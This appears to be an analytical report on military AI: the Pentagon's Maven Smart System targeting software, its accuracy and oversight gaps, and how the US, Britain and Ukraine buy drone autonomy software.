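The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main command software. It grew out of a small 2017 project on drone video, whereas GenAI.mil opened to the whole Pentagon at once. Maven had over 100,000 users by September 2026 and is the best-documented case of a military AI pilot on its way to becoming a permanent programme. Officials have published a good deal about its speed but very little about its error rate.

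### From drone video to a shared map

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon's intelligence office set up Project Maven to find and label objects in that video with computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

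The project's first director, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. He found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, and the work moved from labelling video to helping artillery units find targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the shift caused friction because the intelligence community had planned to spend the money on its own analysis.

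The name "Maven" now refers to both a set of image-recognition algorithms and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software in which commanders see the results of those algorithms alongside much other data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the algorithms in December 2022, and they became a programme of record, with an approved budget line and a responsible manager, in November 2023. The Maven Smart System did not get the same status until the Pentagon ordered the change in 2026.

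### How a detection becomes a target

The Smart System puts many kinds of information on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Available sources include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces.

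Suppose an algorithm marks a shape in a satellite image as a missile launcher. The mark appears on a map layer that the whole staff can see in real time, as the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes. The label is provisional until an analyst compares it with other evidence and accepts or rejects it.

If an analyst accepts a detection, a user can turn it into a proposed target with a few clicks. The software then ranks, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft or guns that could strike the target, and the user picks one. The request goes to the chain of command for approval. After the strike, staff use the software's map to check the damage.

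American targeting doctrine requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. The Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven show where a user clicks, but not how long anyone must review the evidence before clicking.

A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), thinks the Maven Smart System could change from a system that finds targets and hands them to people for review into one in which staff do the targeting itself. The official called that change "a big deal".

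### Twenty people or two thousand?

Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and former naval officer, published the best early study of the system. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They also watched one of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which units practise finding and striking targets, sometimes with live ammunition.

She reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient targeting cell in American history.

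The comparison is valid only if the two groups did the same job equally well. But the 2003 cell worked in a war, and the corps was firing at practice targets. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, because she left out details of a system in active use. Some of the saving may also come from twenty years of better sensors and networks rather than from the software.

The count of 20 people covers only the targeting cell. Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers, and other companies built and tested the algorithms. If another 180 people outside the cell supported its work, and the 2003 cell needed no such support, the reduction in staff would still be large, but it would be ten to one instead of a hundred to one.

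Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to choose or reject a target. A team of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision if only one person reviewed it.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports less favorable results from the corps's own evaluations, in which Maven correctly identified 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. These figures date from 2024, and the Pentagon has published nothing newer. They also compare the software alone with analysts working without it, although the system is designed for people to check the software's output. An analyst who corrected most of the software's mistakes could do better than either one alone.

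Probasco found that some soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, and worked with developers to improve one that performed worse as the weather changed. The 18th Airborne Corps's deputy commander, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, gave the system a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute. That speed is compatible with Cogbill's grade, because a target can be passed quickly and still be wrong.

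### Growth at home and in NATO

| Date | Money | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract with a $480 million ceiling | Five combatant commands planned |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029 | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | No new figure | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | $2.3 billion requested for fiscal 2027, shared with another programme | Over 100,000 |

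Both 2026 user counts in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) come from James Mazol, a deputy under secretary. Palantir has said the number of users doubles every six months. That fits the growth up to January 2026, but the next doubling took about eight months. Mazol did not define a user, so the counts may include people who log in once a month.

The next increase may come from accounts that commands issue in bulk. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since 1 October the Marine Corps has told its organisations at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. Some account holders may not use the software, so the number of accounts is not a reliable measure of use.

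The $2.3 billion request also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles, and CSIS does not say how the Pentagon would divide the money. Even half the request would nearly equal the five-year ceiling on the earlier contract.

NATO finalised the purchase of its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations, planned to start using it within 30 days. The software suits an alliance because it can limit what each user sees by role and clearance. NATO members had already joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. The alliance would have to publish test results or usage figures before outsiders could judge how well the system works there.

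### Language models and agents inside Maven

The image algorithms find objects, and language models let users ask questions about them. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools for this. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build functions that use language models without writing code. The documents show what Palantir offers, but not which of these tools, if any, a particular unit uses.

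Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can look for patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told her that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would amount to a fiftyfold increase, enough to take a force from 100 targets a day to 5,000. How the official measured them is not public.

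These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier and said that integrating another on classified networks took a lot of work. Palantir says its software can run many models, but staff would need to retest any assistant they had built around Claude.

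Agent Network, one of the seven projects in Hegseth's January strategy, goes further. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

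The announcement contains no test results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects and had said nothing about their status. The June announcement is a partial exception because it reports a project's launch, but it does not show that the project works. The statement about autonomy also omits how the agents choose which findings a commander sees, the same problem as with the target-ranking agent described earlier.

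Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites the software executive Vishal Sikka, who argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This is a weaker objection to an agent than to a single answer, because an agent can take many steps and pass calculations to ordinary programs. In the same article, an unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project said that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible. The Marine Corps had the same worry about much simpler office agents.

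### The war with Iran

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. By March, every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) also reported that Claude was integrated into Maven and that American forces were using the system widely against Iran.

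| Claim | Who made it | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, on the record, in Harper | How many of the targets Maven found |
| Maven helped strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS | How many were on target lists before the war |
| Forces used Claude through Maven against Iran | Press reports cited by CSIS | Which tasks Claude did, and who checked them |
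| Forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro | Press reports cited by CSIS | Whether the Palantir system involved was Maven |
| Project Maven accelerated targeting to 5,000 in a single day | Project Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry | Whether this was a capacity or a day's actual work |

Stanley said that Maven "helped", which could mean that it found a target, matched a weapon to it or only displayed it on a map. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day, a much larger role. American planners presumably had lists of Iranian targets before the war, and ranking an existing list is quite different from choosing the targets. The figure of 5,000 a day can't describe the usual pace, since at that rate the whole campaign would have taken less than three days.

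This evidence does not show that AI ran the war. A former senior defence official, also unnamed, rejected that claim in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), but conceded that Stanley's video demonstration made it an easy conclusion to reach.

Kane and Chaudhry criticise how quickly the Pentagon has adopted AI, but do not attribute any particular mistaken strike to Maven. They write that the evidence on the American strike that killed 156 people at an Iranian school points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. Maven is meant to join databases, but the combined map can still show an old entry for a building whose use has changed.

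### What changes when the pilot becomes permanent

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. Michael's office could extend the deadline if a step in the transition would disrupt service to troops. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

The most immediate change is to the budget, because a programme of record gets its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. In its early years the corps's project ran mostly on research contracts, and some companies worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract. Programme-of-record status also prompts the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which Probasco told DefenseScoop they tend to neglect until then. The Army was already preparing an eight-hour course for operators in early 2026, according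 to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

Permanent status could also slow Maven's development. The corps improved the system in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise, and sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better. Probasco doubts that Maven would have grown so quickly as a programme of record. She worries that the new status may now "squash the innovation" that made it popular.

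Feinberg wrote that the change would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and "clear lines of accountability". His order also moves the job of formally accepting the Smart System's security risks from NGA to Michael's directorate, which already oversees the AI office that runs the system. A single chain of command can settle problems faster, but the people who accept the risks will work for the official who has to deliver the software. Outside checks are also weaker because Hegseth halved the staff of the operational testing office.

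NGA's experience shows that programme-of-record status does not guarantee good management. The inspectors general's February 2026 evaluation of the agency's part of Maven is classified, but NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises it publicly. According to the summary, NGA had made significant progress in putting Maven to use, but more than two years after its part became a programme of record, it had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop and maintain. Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists the evaluation's single recommendation as open. The Pentagon also would not confirm in November who directs the Smart System, which leaves a more basic gap in accountability.

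The new status deepens the military's dependence on Palantir. Feinberg told officials to move the system's contracts to the company's large Army agreement. He also asked Michael to consider placing Maven permanently under a possible new office for the effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. The Pentagon would not say whether Maven would become the centrepiece of that effort. The former official told DefenseScoop that making Palantir's product the platform for the whole effort would "lock them in for a decade". Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Stanley, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Each system the military shuts down leaves it with one fewer alternative if Palantir raises its prices or the software fails.

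The Pentagon owns the data in the system and the interfaces that connect it to other software, according to the Marine Corps's order. That ownership would help a competitor take over, but it does not include Palantir's code. NGA officials told GAO they had struggled to work out which rights they needed to keep future contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers and contracting staff but still wanted more training.

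### Commanders and critics

Commanders like Maven because it saves them from collecting information by hand. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, a ten-hour shift left 18 minutes for analysis.

The commands that commented on the March order were positive. Northern Command expected no disruption and welcomed the stable funding, and Transportation Command had no concerns. Most other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. Probasco thinks Maven is growing because people like it, which is good evidence that it is useful. Users are less able to judge its accuracy, because they may never learn about a target it missed or mislabelled.

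Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon cannot show how well the system performs. They claim that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of its identifications during the Iran war were correct. They cannot know what classified records contain, and the early project did hire a company to test its algorithms continuously, but their complaint about public evidence is sound. They also point out that Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for military AI, and that by August the department had missed its deadlines for all three.

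The two sides disagree more about how to use the time the software saves than about the software itself. A headquarters can use that time to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets, and the figures officials quote from Iran all concern the number of targets. Faster work also raises the risk of automation bias.

Kane and Chaudhry want independent laboratories to compare Maven with human analysts on classified data, as the 18th Airborne Corps did, and to repeat the test with every new model. They also want experiments on how carefully operators check the system's output at wartime speed. The Pentagon could publish the overall error rates without revealing which targets or sensors the testers used.

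## Drone programmes: buying the autonomy apart from the vehicle

Maven helps commanders choose targets, but other software flies the drones that might attack those targets. Armed forces have usually bought that software from the company that built the aircraft. The US Air Force now buys much of the software separately for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Pentagon's Replicator programme and Britain's commandos have bought software to coordinate vehicles from several makers. Ukraine lets front-line units pick their own equipment and rewards them for verified strikes.

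### Why the Air Force split the purchase

An aircraft can serve for decades, while an enemy can change its jamming or tactics within weeks. If one company controls both the aircraft and its software, the air force depends on that company for every change. Buying the two separately lets the air force replace a poor software supplier and keep the aircraft. But the air force then has to make sure the two products work together, a job it could otherwise leave to the manufacturer.

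CCA followed a decade of research that included AI experiments in three converted F-16 fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft. That July it picked five firms to work on the autonomy software, Albon (2024) reported in *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*. It kept the firms' names secret and did not confirm until early 2026 that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had gone forward, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

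The software is itself split into flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and safe, and mission software, which works out how to carry out a pilot's orders. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the drones, called mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a panel of Air Force officers.

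| Part | Who provides it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and flight software | General Atomics (FQ-42) and Anduril (FQ-44) | Flies safely and performs basic functions |
| Mission software | A pool of six companies | Turns a pilot's orders into tactics |
| Autonomy Government Reference Architecture | The government owns it | Sets the standard that connects mission software to any aircraft |
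| Pilot's tablet | The same display for every CCA | Sends orders and shows what the drone is doing |

### Testing one company's software on another's aircraft

In February 2026 Collins's software flew General Atomics' drone for over four hours, following commands from a person on the ground. Shield AI's software flew Anduril's drone the same month. On 24 February that drone switched in mid-air from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own and repeated the test tasks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

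Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said the work proved that the Air Force was not locked into one supplier. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, he also said the best algorithms could run on any aircraft that met the standard. The February flights support his first claim better than his second. They showed that a company can put its software on another company's aircraft, but each outside supplier's software flew on only one type. A stronger test would run Collins's software on Anduril's drone and Shield AI's on General Atomics', then compare the results on the same tasks.

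General Atomics' president traced the April crash of a YFQ-42 to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The autopilot is part of the flight software, on which the mission software depends, so changing the mission software supplier would not have removed the fault. Responsibility could be harder to settle if one company's mission software ordered a turn that another company's autopilot handled badly. Each supplier could show that its own product had passed its tests. The Air Force owns the standard that connects the two products, so it would have to work out which supplier had broken the standard, or whether the standard had a gap.

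### Paying for software that pilots like

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft and separately put six companies into a six-year pool for mission software. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service is funding three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, through the first of two six-month competitions. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 but can buy licences from any of the six throughout the contract.

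Anduril, one of the three competitors, also builds one of the aircraft, so it knows that aircraft's flight software better than the other two do. The common standard should reduce this advantage if the Air Force checks that Anduril gives its rivals the same technical information it gives its own programmers.

The Air Force will pay a supplier's whole licence fee only if the software meets pilots' needs and reflects their feedback. This gives the supplier a reason, even after winning the contract, to fix what pilots dislike. It may also reward software that is pleasant to use over software that is easy to check. Helfrich said pilots at first wanted to see and control every detail of what the drone did. After watching it perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and gave broader orders, like plays in a football game.

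Jensen called the mental burden of managing the drones "quite high", so delegating more to the software makes sense if it has proved reliable. But a long run of good performance can increase automation bias. The Air Force could therefore tie part of the fee to how often pilots catch faults that testers have planted in the simulator.

Money for later changes may be easier to get. According to Holland & Knight, a January 2026 memorandum requires each of the Pentagon's portfolio executives, including Helfrich, to set aside funds from the 2028 budget onwards for software upgrades and component swaps.

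### Orders, airspace and lost links

A pilot in a crewed fighter uses a tablet to send the drone orders over a data link, and the drone reports back what it is doing. The Air Force calls the drone semi-autonomous. If it uses the term as Directive 3000.09 does, an operator has to select the targets. Consistent with this reading, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, wants the next exercise to show whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

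Jensen expects control of the drone to pass between people during a flight, with potentially dozens of them dealing with the aircraft in a day, and the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to hand drones to one another. Suppose one pilot marks a target, hands the drone over and turns for home, and the target then flies towards a civilian airliner. The second pilot needs to know that an attack is pending and how to cancel it. A log of handovers would help investigators afterwards, but to prevent such a mistake, the tablet would have to show the pending order during the handover.

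Limits on area start with ordinary air traffic practice. In a formation of 150 aircraft, each group gets its own block of airspace. Jensen's first tests of the software, like those for a student pilot, include checking whether it stays in its block and avoids other aircraft. These blocks prevent collisions but do not limit where a missile goes after launch or how long an attack order remains valid, so the pilot or mission planner would have to set those limits separately.

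An enemy will try to jam a drone's data link, but neither the June contract announcement nor the officers' panel covers what the drone does when it loses that link. It could fly home, circle until the link returns or finish its last order. Flying home is the safest choice in training, but in a war it would let an enemy take drones out of the fight by jamming them. Finishing the order keeps the drone useful but takes away the pilot's chance to call off an attack. A purchase contract could specify what the drone does for each type of order, for instance by letting a drone without a link continue a patrol but not fire.

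Updates raise a similar conflict between speed and control. Jensen's "dream" is to fly, report a fault to the supplier and have a corrected version the next morning, though he thinks this may be some way off. Keeping flight software separate helps, because a change in tactics need not require a new assessment of whether the aircraft is safe to fly. But the new version might break off an attack later than the old one, or approach a target differently. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, said on the same panel that the service had not yet worked out how to train pilots for such changes.

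If three suppliers each released a monthly update for two types of aircraft, the Air Force would have 72 combinations of software and aircraft to test in a year, not counting the different fighters the orders could come from. Automated simulation could cover most of this work, but it could miss effects such as wind shear, which Helfrich said the team was still learning to allow for, so some versions would need real flights. The Pentagon's operational testing office would monitor the testing with half its former staff.

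After a flight, crews need to know why the drone acted as it did. In early debriefings, engineers searched through code for the answer, which Jensen considered useless to pilots. He would like to ask a language model instead. Such a model could give a convincing but wrong explanation, so the debriefing should also show the recorded sensor data and commands behind each answer.

### CCA in late 2026

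By December 2026 the aircraft were flying with crewed fighters but were still years from routine service. In October the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). A YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, according to a 1 December report (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The target was digital, so the test is better evidence that the aircraft can release a missile safely than that it can tell a real enemy from a friend.

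Two drones of each type then flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Bartlett expected them to play only a small role, with building trust as one of the main goals.

The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade, wants at least 500 by 2032 and intends to field about 1,000 eventually. It has not published a price. Helfrich said each would cost roughly a third as much as an F-35. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) puts that at under $30 million per CCA. The Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion to buy them in fiscal 2027. At $27.5 million each, that would pay for at most 36, with nothing left for spare parts or software licences. Production depends on Congress passing the 2027 budget.

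### Replicator and the software for swarms

Replicator was a Pentagon programme to buy much cheaper vehicles much faster. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two budget years on aerial drones, drone boats and other systems cheap enough to lose. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands.

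The vehicles came from different companies, so the Pentagon also needed software to make them work together. In November 2024 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to develop software for coordinating mixed groups of drones, and four other companies to keep the drones connected when an enemy interferes with their communications. This differs from the CCA purchase because the software assigns work across a group, while each vehicle may keep its own maker's steering software.

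One person cannot approve every movement of 500 drones. The operator would more likely give the group a task, an area and a time limit, then watch for exceptions. The operator would rely mostly on those limits to control the drones, particularly if some lost contact, so a buyer should test whether a disconnected drone stops when its time runs out and whether the rest of the group wrongly takes over its target.

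In 2025 the Pentagon handed Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it placed under Special Operations Command. That put the programme closer to people who would use the drones. The number of drones delivered is a poor measure of the group's success, because the military could store thousands that no unit can operate together. More useful measures would be how many different vehicles one crew can control under jamming and how often those vehicles attack the wrong target.

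Swarm Forge, a project in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, pairs elite units with technology companies. The strategy calls for feedback from the field within days instead of years, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, Swarm Forge was among the projects that missed their July deadline for a demonstration. The project shows how the Pentagon wants to experiment, but outsiders can't judge what its swarms can do until the Pentagon publishes results.

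### Britain's commandos

Britain has bought software to coordinate the mix of equipment that one of its forces already owns. On 12 November 2026 the Royal Navy announced a "multi-million pound" deal for Cobalt, made by Arondite, which also supplies Britain's software for swapping AI models. Cobalt will connect all of UK Commando Force's sensors, autonomous vehicles and data feeds, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). Norwegian units will be able to test it with the commandos during upcoming deployments.

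The chief of the defence staff, Sir Richard Knighton, said it would help commandos decide "faster than any adversary". The announcement does not specify who approves an action, how far a vehicle may go or what happens when it loses contact. Britain's general policy on defence AI covers some of this by requiring the project team to state where people are involved and to repeat its risk assessment whenever a change alters the risks.

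That second duty could matter a great deal here because the ministry wants Cobalt to let it add new hardware and AI quickly. If commandos connected a new armed drone to software that had only relayed camera images, the software might need no new code, but a mistake in the software could now kill someone. The team should treat the new connection as a change to the whole system, even if the drone and the software have each passed their own tests.

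### Ukraine's market and its points

Ukraine gives combat units much more of the choice. In 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, opened an online market where units can order drones, ground robots and components. Crews earn points for strikes by uploading video to Delta, the military's battlefield software. Once officials verify the hit, the unit can spend its points in the market. Units also receive drones through central supply.

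The feedback loop can take only weeks, while a central contract often takes months to change. If Russian jamming defeats a drone, crews stop ordering it and the manufacturer loses sales until it fixes the problem. The government also learns which products units choose when they have to give up something else to get them. American pilots' feedback affects how much the Air Force pays for CCA software, but a Ukrainian unit can switch suppliers without waiting for a contracting officer.

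Ukrainian officials can influence which targets drone crews attack, without giving an order, by changing how many points each target earns. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points, and the government doubled the reward for killing an infantryman from six points to 12. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a crew with one drone has a 5 percent chance of destroying a tank and a 30 percent chance of killing an infantryman. Attacking the tank would earn two points on average. Attacking the infantryman would have earned 1.8 points under the old reward and would earn 3.6 under the new one, so a crew that wanted points would now switch from the tank to the infantryman.

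The points may also reward the wrong behaviour. Some soldiers complained in 2025 that units claimed one another's hits or struck disabled vehicles again to earn points. A crew earns nothing for holding its fire because a figure might be a civilian. Units in quiet sectors have fewer chances to earn equipment, although central supply reduces this disadvantage. The government has also used the points to encourage restraint, offering 120 for helping to capture a soldier alive.

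Ukrainian crews usually steer drones by live video and choose the target themselves. Jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres, so some manufacturers sell small guidance modules that fit other companies' drones. The operator locks on to a target and the module finishes the attack without a signal. The operator's last chance to change course may therefore come before the drone is close enough to show the target clearly.

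Ukraine can retest such modules partly in combat, because a failed update usually means losing a cheap drone. The Air Force cannot risk an aircraft worth more than $20 million that way. But combat use mostly reveals updates that make drones miss. If an update made a module more likely to drift from a military truck to a civilian van, the video might still show a hit. The officials who verify strikes already have much of the footage needed to find such errors, but someone other than the people awarding points would have to review a sample for mistaken targets.
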